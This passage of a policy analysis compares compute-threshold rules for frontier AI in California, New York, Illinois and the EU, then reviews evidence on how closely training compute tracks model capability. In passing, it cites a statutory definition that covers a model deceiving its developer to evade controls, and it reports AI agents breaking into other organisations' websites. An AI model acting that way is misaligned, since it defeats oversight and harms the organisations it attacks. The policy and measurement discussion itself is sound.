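In California, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, such as failing to file a required document or to follow the company's own framework. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that barely qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The California and New York penalties for missing reports apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report, but neither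 law sets a fine for failing to do so.

### New York's registration

New York comes closest of any state to collecting information about who trains frontier models. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless it has filed a current disclosure statement with the DIGIT office and paid its share of the office's costs.

The statement must contain:

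- the developer's identity and every name it does business under;
- the address of its headquarters and of each office in New York State;
- for a private company, everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and those who did in the previous five years (for a public company, only owners of 50% or more);
- the names and details of three contacts who will answer government inquiries.

The developer must renew its filing every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. If the developer fails to file, DIGIT can fine it $1,000 a day after a hearing. DIGIT must also publish a list of the developers that have filed.

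The statute does not require a list of models, their compute or the data centres where the company trained them, which are often in different states from its offices. A developer that trains in Texas and only offers its model in New York may have no reason to register until it is ready to release the model. But the published list will be an official record of which large companies accept that they have trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations. The federal government never published the equivalent information from its 2024 survey.

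DIGIT could collect more without a new law. The statement must include "all the information required by the office", and DIGIT can adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. Training compute, start dates and sites could plausibly qualify, although a developer might argue that they have little to do with safety.

Developers will have some of these figures ready. The National Law Review article advises companies to write a memorandum recording which models count as frontier models and the computing assumptions behind that conclusion. Under current law, the memorandum stays in the company's files.

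Illinois also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with its emergency management agency by 1 January 2027, according to *Illinois SB 315*, a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that large developers must also hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year, which California and New York do not require. The audit requirement starts in 2028. An auditor might need training records to confirm which models the law covers, but the law does not appear to require a compute figure in the audit's results.

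### The EU's threshold and notification duty

The EU AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning companies that put such models on the European market. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model is normally general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers have had to keep technical documentation since August 2025, but they have until August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025.

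Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks they could pose across the EU, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The EU AI Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its cumulative training compute is above 10^25 operations.

The EU's lower threshold covers models trained on much smaller clusters. A developer using 10,000 H100s at 35% utilisation would reach 10^25 operations in about 33 days, but would need about 11 months to reach the American states' threshold.

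The Act allows for the presumption being wrong in either direction. When notifying the Commission, a provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite its compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include its number of parameters, its benchmark results and how many businesses use it. Compute is also a criterion, and estimated training cost, training time or energy consumption can indicate it when the number of operations isn't available. The state laws have neither option. Whether they cover a model depends on whether its training compute exceeds 10^26 operations, regardless of how capable or harmless it is.

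A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the threshold or it becomes known that the model will. Under the guidelines, providers are expected to estimate the total compute before the main pre-training run starts, because they have to allocate the chips in advance. For the run starting on 1 February, the provider should therefore notify the Commission by mid-February, about 11 weeks before the run ends. The notification must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold, in practice an estimate of its compute.

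The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk while respecting trade secrets. The list identifies which models the rules cover but doesn't have to include their compute totals.

A recital to the Act (introductory text that explains the law's purpose) excludes from this duty models used only in internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service and do not affect people's rights in the EU. The state laws are stronger on internal use, because their quarterly summaries deal with it specifically.

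#### Which operations count

The EU's total covers activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before release, including pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training text written by another model). The state laws list the original run and later modifications, but not synthetic data. A developer that spends 3 × 10^25 operations generating text and 8 × 10^25 training on it would have a total of 1.1 × 10^26 under the EU's method. Under a narrower reading of the state laws, it could conclude that it had used 8 × 10^25 and was not covered. The EU's total is also easier to reproduce, since the Commission has published formulas and a margin of error, while the state statutes give only a threshold and a list of stages.

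The guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after its main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The model's total compute therefore keeps growing and may pass the threshold of 10^25 operations during later reinforcement learning. The provider must then notify the Commission.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider in its own right if the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. Companies often don't know the original figure. If they can't estimate it either, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for original models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others.

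This rule is clearer than the states' definitions, but it doesn't capture every case. In the earlier example, a second company added 2 × 10^25 operations to a model that had taken 9 × 10^25. The first company still has its duties in the EU because its model was far above 10^25, but the second has no duties as a provider for its changes because they used less than a third of the original compute. The one-third rule excludes minor adjustments on the assumption that a small amount of additional compute will not change a model's risks much.

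### The EU's technical documentation

The Act's list of required documentation is the most extensive legal request for run metadata among these regimes. For every general-purpose model, a provider has to record:

- the computational resources used for training, for example the number of operations;
- the training time;
- the model's known or estimated energy consumption;
- its architecture and number of parameters;
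- information about its training data, training methods and main design choices.

Providers of models with systemic risk also have to describe their evaluations and any adversarial testing. Providers of open-source models don't have to keep this documentation unless the model has systemic risk.

The list does not include the training site, so the EU's records do not necessarily show which country or data centre a model was trained in. The energy figure may also add nothing to the compute total, because the Act lets a provider that does not know its model's energy consumption base the figure on the computational resources used.

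The duration is more informative because a regulator can combine it with the compute total. A run of 2.7 × 10^26 operations over 90 days needs an average speed of about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second, which would take the equivalent of at least 35,000 or so H100s running constantly at peak speed. The code of practice, a voluntary document that providers can use to show that they comply, also has a documentation form that asks for the type of chip and for training time in both calendar days and hardware days. If the provider reports 90 calendar days and nine million H100-days, the regulator can work out that the run used about 100,000 chips on average, without asking for the size of the cluster. The compute total then implies about 35% utilisation.

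A provider has to supply the technical documentation only if the Commission's AI Office or a national authority asks for it, and officials must keep it confidential. The Commission therefore learns a model's approximate compute from the notification, but learns its training time and energy use only if it asks. Companies that build products on the model get separate information about its capabilities and limits. That information does not include compute, training time or energy use. The public gets a summary of the training content but not the technical documentation.

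The maximum fine for a provider is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that is about $300 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

### The four regimes compared

The table sets the laws out as they stood in December 2026. "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
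|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Main compute threshold | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^25 |
| Later fine-tuning by the developer counts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and so does generating synthetic data |
| Exceptions to the threshold | None | None | None | Commission can designate smaller models; providers can contest the presumption |
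| Extra test for the heaviest duties | Large | Large | Large | None |
| Registration or notification | None | Disclosure statement from large developers | Disclosure statement from large developers | Notification within two weeks |
| Compute total goes to a regulator | No | No, but DIGIT could add it | No | Yes, through notification |
| Training time and energy use | No | No | No | On request |
| Training site | No | No | No | No |
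| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay, with deadlines by severity in the code of practice |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### Choosing and revising the threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) regarded compute as a useful measure of the cost of developing a model, but recommended that for most regulatory purposes it be combined with other measures, such as how a model performs in tests and how many people use it. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published the report three months before the state's legislators passed SB 53, which credits the group with recommending sound principles.

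SB 53 combines two measures, training compute and revenue. The revenue measure keeps the burden off small companies, as the legislators intended, but it doesn't indicate how dangerous a model is. The law has no way to add a model because it performs alarmingly in tests or reaches hundreds of millions of people. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Its latest models fell below the law's threshold of 10^26 operations, but US government tests had found them much easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

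Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models currently exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations, and that analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If these projections are right, the threshold will cover ordinary large models and no longer single out the most advanced developers.

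Each regime has a procedure for updating its threshold. The European Commission can itself amend the EU threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York's DIGIT will recommend changes in annual reports from 2028.

California also requires the department to consider whether a definition lets a company tell before training that the law will cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether someone other than the developer can verify the result. Compute does well on the first two criteria but less well on the third, because the developer usually holds the only complete records. Outsiders with access to a model can repeat a capability test, but that test fails the first criterion because no one can run it before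 the model is trained.

### How the laws have worked so far

By December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, but there was little public evidence of how well it was working. The incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services will not start publishing anonymised annual reports on incidents until 2027. The state attorney general does not appear to have collected a penalty under the law. Across the country, attorneys general suing over AI harms have generally relied on broader consumer protection laws, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

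The same article mentions that a few states have filed or are considering legal actions over AI agents that broke into other organisations' websites. Developers probably don't have to report most such incidents under SB 53. A reportable "critical safety incident" must involve death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, or a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in to a company's database that caused $10 million in damage would not qualify unless the agent had also deceived its developer in that way.

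New York has been setting up its AI oversight office, DIGIT, before the law it will administer takes effect. Governor Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DIGIT's registration portal opened on 10 November, and large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have until 1 January to register. A spokesperson declined to explain how the state would pursue companies that fail to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the state's AI laws, and she was still hiring lawyers for it at the end of the month. A new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks.

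Federal policy could still override the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would limit what states can add.

The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. Notifications and document requests are confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge whether providers have given the Commission useful compute figures on time.

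Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, that the choices California makes now will shape how it manages AI risks for years. These include which companies the law should cover, how much detail a safety framework needs, and how officials should sort incident reports so that serious ones get attention quickly. The statute lists the topics a framework must address but sets no standard for how fully a developer must address them. The group supports the law's basic approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence while the government checks their claims. Some of its members have since joined companies with an interest in the result, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who is now at Anthropic.

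Singer and colleagues also want California to improve its ability to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. Figures on chip usage would help with that preparation, as they would under Trahan's federal proposal. The state does not get these figures under SB 53, though a developer's summary of the risks from internal use might mention them.

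## How closely training compute tracks capability

A compute threshold can identify dangerous models only if training compute is a reasonable guide to capability. Researchers have checked this by comparing the compute and benchmark scores of many models. Compute predicts scores well among models that one developer trains in the same way at different sizes, but much less well across developers. The same number of operations also yields more capability every year, because developers keep finding more efficient ways to train.

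### Fit within and across model families

The expectation that more compute brings more capability comes from scaling laws. These are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate a model's prediction error to its training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the error by roughly the same proportion. But regulators care about abilities such as writing software or planning an experiment, which prediction error does not directly measure.

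Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, looked at abilities more directly. They collected benchmark scores for 77 publicly available base models, which have been through pre-training only. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models that a developer trains to the same recipe at several sizes, such as Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. The researchers then used a statistical technique to find a few underlying quantities that account for most of the differences in scores. One of these, which they call general capability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation.

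Where a developer had published a model's size and the amount of training data, its compute was estimated with the parameter method. Within each model family, general capability rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9. R² is the share of the variation in capability that the fitted line accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit. This is a strong result, but most families contain only three to five sizes, and a high R² is easier to get with so few points.

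The lines for different families have different slopes and heights because some developers get more capability from each operation than others. To see how much this matters, Ruan and his colleagues fitted their formulas to the 47 weaker models and used them to predict how the other 30 would do on tasks such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Predictions from training compute were much less accurate than those from scores on ordinary benchmarks. Using benchmark scores and formulas fitted only to weaker models, they could also predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent on tasks that take many steps. They could not try this with compute because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute.

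This suggests that once a model exists, a few standard test scores are more useful to a regulator than a compute total. But the evidence comes mainly from small models. The 47 weaker models each used at most 8.4 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold.

The way a test is scored also affects the fit. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, compared compute with several measures of performance on the same multiple-choice questions. The correlation was strongest for the probability that a model gave to the correct answer out of everything it could have written. It weakened when they calculated that probability over only the listed answers, and weakened further when they marked each question right or wrong. For example, if a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 15%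 and a larger one gives it 30%, but both give a wrong answer 40%, both are marked wrong even though the larger model has clearly improved.

Tests for dangerous abilities are often pass-or-fail. For example, a test may record only whether a model completes a cyberattack, so training compute may rise steadily for some time before the results change.

### Epoch AI's capability scale

Comparing models from different years is harder because benchmarks become too easy. Every new model may score close to 100% on a test that was difficult in 2022, and the tests that replace it may be too hard for older models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale. Most of the team works at Epoch AI, and the rest work at Google DeepMind, which funded the study.

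Their formula for the score of a model on a benchmark is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α controls how quickly scores rise on that benchmark, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, without using any information about compute or release dates. GPT-4, from March 2023, comes out at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 2.65. Epoch AI now uses the same approach for its Capabilities Index, with rescaled numbers.

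Ho and colleagues then added training compute:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here F is the number of operations and ln is the natural logarithm. The slope k measures how much capability a developer gains by increasing compute alone, and b reflects the quality of the developer's methods and data. Estimates of k from three model families (the original Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1) average 0.168. At that value, ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 points, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

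Better methods contribute at least as much as compute. The most capable models have improved by about 0.55 points a year, and the researchers attribute about 0.30 of that to rising b. The remaining 0.25 or so is close to what the formula predicts from compute alone, since fourfold annual growth in the largest runs would add 0.168 × ln(4), or 0.23 points.

A compute total is therefore hard to interpret without a date. At these rates, about 16 months of progress in methods raises capability as much as a tenfold increase in compute, so a model trained with 10^25 operations in late 2026 should be about as capable as one trained with 10^26 in the summer of 2025. A regulator that collects both the total and the training dates, as the EU can, is better able to estimate a model's capability than one that learns only that a company has passed a threshold.

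Even a perfect estimate of general capability would leave uncertainty about particular skills. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the capability scale accounts for 71% of the variation on average. Anthropic's Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicts, while Google's Gemini models do better on one that involves images. A government worried about cyberattacks has to estimate general capability from compute and then hacking skill from general capability, and both estimates are uncertain. The benchmarks in the study also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and Ho and colleagues accept that a single number cannot fully describe a model.

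### How quickly the compute needed for a capability falls

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the factor by which the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), led by Anson Ho, put this factor at about 3. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues gave a central estimate of about 6, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

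The range is so wide mainly because k is uncertain. If compute does little for capability, then better methods must explain more of the improvement that everyone has observed. The Llama 2 models imply an annual factor of about 4 and the Llama 3.1 models about 20. The researchers are suspicious of the second figure but kept it because they had no strong reason to leave it out. Other methods gave other answers:

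- When they estimated k from every model with a known compute total, progress at the frontier of capability came to 2.7 times a year.
- A simple regression on compute and release date gave about 20.
- Comparing later models directly with earlier ones of similar capability gave anything from 2 to 400, depending on the level of capability, with a median of about 10.

Developers have improved their methods while enlarging their training runs, so it is difficult to tell how much each contributed to capability. Comparing a single pair of models can also be misleading. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, xAI's flagship, and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Ho and colleagues point out that treating this as a month's progress would imply that the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, each year.

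A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, has estimated that after a leading model first reaches a capability, the compute needed to match it falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. This is called catch-up progress. Companies that follow can copy methods the leader has already shown to work, and can sometimes train on the output of its model, so they plausibly improve faster than the leaders do. Ho and colleagues excluded models trained on such output from their main estimate.

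The table shows what the different rates would mean for a capability that takes 10^26 operations to reach today.

| Annual factor | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

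If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 6 each year, a developer that needs about 36,000 H100s for three months today could get the same result two years later with about 1,000, also for three months. If it falls by a factor of 60 each year, those 1,000 chips would need only about a day. Catch-up progress probably doesn't continue at the faster rate for two full years.

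Even the slowest of these rates matters for laws whose thresholds stay fixed for years. The American threshold of 10^26 operations dates from October 2023. Three years later, a developer could have matched the capability that 10^26 operations produced then with 3.7 × 10^24 operations if efficiency improved by a factor of 3 a year, or 4.6 × 10^23 at a factor of 6. Both totals are also below the EU's threshold.

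These calculations assume that progress is equally fast at every scale. A new method might help a run of 10^25 operations more than one of 10^21, but Ho and colleagues had too little data to test this.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI used to train each new generation of its GPT models with about a hundred times the compute of the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for pre-training, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* in the AI policy publication Transformer. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, in February 2025. This comparison covers only each model's final training run, and the exact totals are uncertain because OpenAI hasn't published them.

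GPT-4.5, which used about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, scored at or above the level predicted by a scaling trend. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a newsletter article by tmychow, fitted the trend to eight Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Meta released them over eight months in 2024, a period short enough for methods to have changed little.

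But GPT-5 was a good deal better, scoring 2.65 to GPT-4.5's 2.09 on the scale that Ho and colleagues use. Ranking the two by compute would have put them in the wrong order.

Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI put more of its effort into post-training, where new techniques for teaching models to reason had made extra compute unusually productive. Until then, most language models had used about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. Epoch AI estimates, roughly and from limited data, that the new techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute by a factor of about ten and get the same performance. In its example, a model that costs $20 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could replace one that costs $200 million and $2 million. OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks that would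 have taken too much time and too many experiments when competitors were already ahead in coding.

The formula from the previous section can be far off for two neighbouring models. Ten times the compute and 23 months of better methods should have placed GPT-4.5 about 0.96 points above GPT-4, but the actual gain was 0.49. GPT-5 should then have gained at most 0.15 from six more months of progress, but it gained 0.56. The formula does much better over the whole period from GPT-4 to GPT-5, predicting a gain of between 0.7 and 1.1 points, depending on how much compute GPT-5 used. The actual gain was 1.05. That isn't an independent test, because Ho and colleagues derived their rate of progress partly from models like these. Still, these results suggest that compute and dates predict the difference between generations fairly well but are a poor guide to which of two current models is better.

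GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider pattern. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute. The compute of the largest runs was growing fivefold a year, a rate that would give a more than 50-fold increase over the same period. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was one of the models that used far more compute than GPT-4, but it did not clearly outperform competitors' best models on benchmarks. A list of the largest training runs would therefore have only partly overlapped with a list of the most capable models.

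In September 2025, Epoch AI expected the divergence to be temporary. Once post-training makes up a large share of total compute, a developer can only keep scaling it by scaling the whole run, so Epoch AI thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. AFP reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra, and a good estimate of that model's compute would test the prediction.

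### A threshold as a screening test

How much a compute threshold tells a regulator depends on the correlation between compute and capability, how many models are dangerous, and where those models fall relative to the threshold. Doctors face the same issue with screening tests, which flag some healthy people and miss some who are ill. The following numbers are invented.

Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, 10 of them are dangerous, and the regulator doesn't know which. Fifteen models are above the compute threshold, including 8 of the dangerous ones. A model picked at random has a 5% chance of being dangerous, but one picked from above the threshold has a 53% chance. A regulator that tests only those 15 models finds 8 of the 10 dangerous ones, with less than a tenth of the work of testing all 200.

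A few years later there are again 200 models, with 15 above the threshold, but better methods have made smaller models more capable, and 40 are now dangerous. Twelve of the 40 are above the threshold.

| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models, out of 200 | 10 | 40 |
| Models above the threshold | 15 | 15 |
| Dangerous models above the threshold | 8 | 12 |
| Chance that a model above the threshold is dangerous | 53% | 80% |
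| Chance that a model below the threshold is dangerous | 1% | 15% |
| Share of dangerous models that the threshold catches | 80% | 30% |

The threshold now looks more accurate than before because 80% of the models it flags are dangerous, but it misses 28 of the 40 dangerous models. A regulator that examined only flagged models would see only the improved accuracy and might conclude that the law was working better. To notice the problem, it would also have to test some models below the threshold.

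Lowering the threshold would catch more of the 28 but would also bring in many harmless models that someone would have to assess. The workload would grow even if the threshold stayed the same, because developers train more large models each year. In April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected a median of 165 models above 10^25 operations and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. A threshold could therefore miss most dangerous models and still cover more models than a government's staff can examine.

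### The dispute over compute thresholds

The best-known criticism of these laws is Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, published in July 2024, when she led the research lab of the AI company Cohere. She called the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another number.

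Her main evidence was that small models were overtaking large ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. She also showed that on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size.

Both comparisons measure size in parameters, and the gap in compute can be much smaller. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B's developer used about 3.5 trillion. The parameter method gives about 7 × 10^23 operations for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon, so Falcon has 22 times the parameters but used only about five times the compute. The leaderboard plot also compares the best small model with every large one, good or bad. It shows that a larger model is not always better, but a regulator also needs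 to know how often it is. The studies of many models suggest that it usually is if the two models date from about the same time.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler responded to Hooker in the August 2024 revision of their paper. They agreed that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, but argued that Hooker had misjudged the purpose of the thresholds and described existing laws inaccurately. They see a threshold only as a way to choose which models regulators examine first, and think most AI rules should not depend on compute. They prefer compute for this first step because developers can easily estimate it before training and cloud providers can check it. Models that use more compute also cost more to train, so a threshold keeps the burden on companies that can afford it.

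*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly describes capability as an imperfect proxy for risk and compute as an even more distant one, and concludes that governments shouldn't use compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

Hooker also wants governments to identify the models that deserve scrutiny, so the two sides are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. She would use an index of several measures, with a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a set percentage of the models released each year. This threshold would not become outdated as a fixed number does. However, it would flag the same proportion of models each year, however many were dangerous, and developers could not be sure before training whether the law would cover their models.

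The remaining disagreement is largely about how many dangerous models fall below the threshold. Hooker doubted that anyone can set it correctly, citing research, including the study by Schaeffer and colleagues, on how hard it is to predict which abilities appear at which scale. Heim and Koessler accept that the uncertainty is great, and that better methods are a reason to lower a threshold over time while the growing number of covered companies is a reason to raise it. They consider "effective compute", which adjusts the total for algorithmic progress, a better indicator in principle but much harder to measure. Later estimates support their point about measurement, since an adjustment that could be anywhere from 1 to 50 times a year is of little use in a statute.

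#### The burden on smaller companies

In autumn 2024, after Governor Newsom had questioned the use of compute in California's SB 1047, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended thresholds on practical grounds. If regulators ignored compute and measured danger directly, the article argues, every developer would have to put every new model through expensive tests. The largest companies could pay for this but many start-ups could not, so abandoning thresholds would strengthen the companies that already dominate the industry. Other measures, such as the number of users, are often available only after release, which is too late to prevent harm. The article proposes that regulators test all models above a compute threshold and restrict only those that the tests show to be dangerous.

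*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (February 2025) adds that how much a mistake matters depends on what the law requires. If a company that passes a threshold only has to register, the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork. The paper also suggests that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate models well themselves. The US government has since begun testing models for cyber capabilities, but only with developers that volunteer.

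Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper based on Hooker's essay, makes the opposite case. It compares compute thresholds with the medical threshold for low birth weight, which has a clear and well-documented link to harm. It argues that when the link is weaker, developers will work to stay under the threshold without reducing the risk, and officials will spend their time on large models that are no more dangerous than smaller ones. Cohere develops AI models and has an interest in how governments regulate them, though so does any company that favours a high threshold.

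#### What has happened since 2024

Some claims on each side are now out of date. In 2024, Hooker and Cohere both objected that the American threshold of 10^26 operations seemed irrelevant to current risks because no existing model met it. Several models have passed it since then.

The arguments for relying on compute have held up less well than those against it. Transformer's article said, correctly at the time, that the best language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, but this was no longer true by the time of GPT-5. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, and they recommended counting only pre-training compute because fine-tuning usually added about 1%. Reasoning techniques began to raise the share used after pre-training around September 2024, a month after Heim and Koessler revised their paper. The EU and the American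 states also count post-training compute, so their laws suit this change better than that proposal does.

Caputo (2025) anticipated part of this in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. He wrote in January 2025 that regulators had been able to forecast roughly what the next model could do, and who would build it, because progress depended on ever-larger pre-training runs. He warned that if that ended, more companies might reach the frontier by different routes. The European Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold would then be less useful than it appears, because officials have to know about a model before they can designate it.

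The spread of capabilities has also become a more pressing problem. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that any capability that appears at the frontier will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described falling compute requirements as the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute, and cited Hooker's essay in support. Transformer's article had deliberately left this problem aside, since its case for thresholds covered only the first appearance of a dangerous capability, not its spread to smaller models.

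The argument about start-ups depends on the assumption that the alternative to a compute filter is a full set of dangerous-capability tests for every model. A cheaper option is to use scores from the standard benchmarks that developers already run. Work by Ruan and his colleagues suggests that these scores predict performance on harder tasks better than compute does. A regulator could ask developers below the threshold for their scores and reserve the dangerous-capability tests for models that stand out. The EU already lists benchmark results among its criteria for designating smaller models. But developers can't supply scores until they have trained the model, so a regulator that wants notice before a run would still have to rely on compute.

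## What a compute total leaves out

A compute total counts every operation equally, whatever its purpose. It also depends on which operations are included, such as those a second model used to write some of the training text. Comparisons between closely related models show how much these choices matter, because the base model stays roughly the same while one other thing changes. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind collected several such comparisons in 2025, and company reports from 2026 add more.

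### Reasoning training

To train a model to reason, a developer gives it problems whose answers a program can check and lets it write out its reasoning at length. Reinforcement learning then makes the reasoning that led to right answers more likely. The finished model writes more before it answers, so it uses more inference compute on each question.

OpenAI's o1 is the best-known example. In its strongest setting, o1-high, it scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while GPT-4o scored 48%. On the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions, o1-high scored 95% and GPT-4o scored 50%. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and thinks that OpenAI would have gained almost nothing by spending the same compute on more pre-training. In the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to model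 families, 10% more compute likewise adds only about 0.016 points on their capability scale.

The scores were measured, but the compute figure is a guess, because OpenAI has not published it and outsiders can't be certain that o1 started from GPT-4o. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of training, since part of o1-high's gain comes from thinking for much longer than GPT-4o before it answers.

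DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner case because the company applied reinforcement learning directly to a known base model. The model solved 10% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, at the start of this training and 71% after 8,000 steps. DeepSeek disclosed more about the model than most developers do, but estimates of the compute used still differ by a factor of more than five. Epoch AI puts the reinforcement learning at a fifth of the base model's pre-training compute, while *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts it at 3.75%, or 100,000 hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. The lower figure appears to compare chip-hours. Chips usually achieve lower utilisation in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, so a count of operations would probably give an even smaller share.

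A compute total includes reasoning training if it covers post-training, as the totals in the EU and the American states do. But reasoning training raised R1-Zero's total by just 4–20%, while the share of competition problems the model solved rose from one in ten to seven in ten. A regulator who saw only the totals before and after would conclude that the two models were about equally capable.

The parameter method also needs a correction for reinforcement learning. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts two operations per parameter for each token the model generates during training, and six more when the model learns from that token. Applying the usual factor of six would therefore miss a quarter of the operations.

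### How large reinforcement learning has become

In 2025, Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- or fivefold a year. At those rates, a developer that used a tenth as much compute for reasoning training as for pre-training would use about the same amount for both within half a year.

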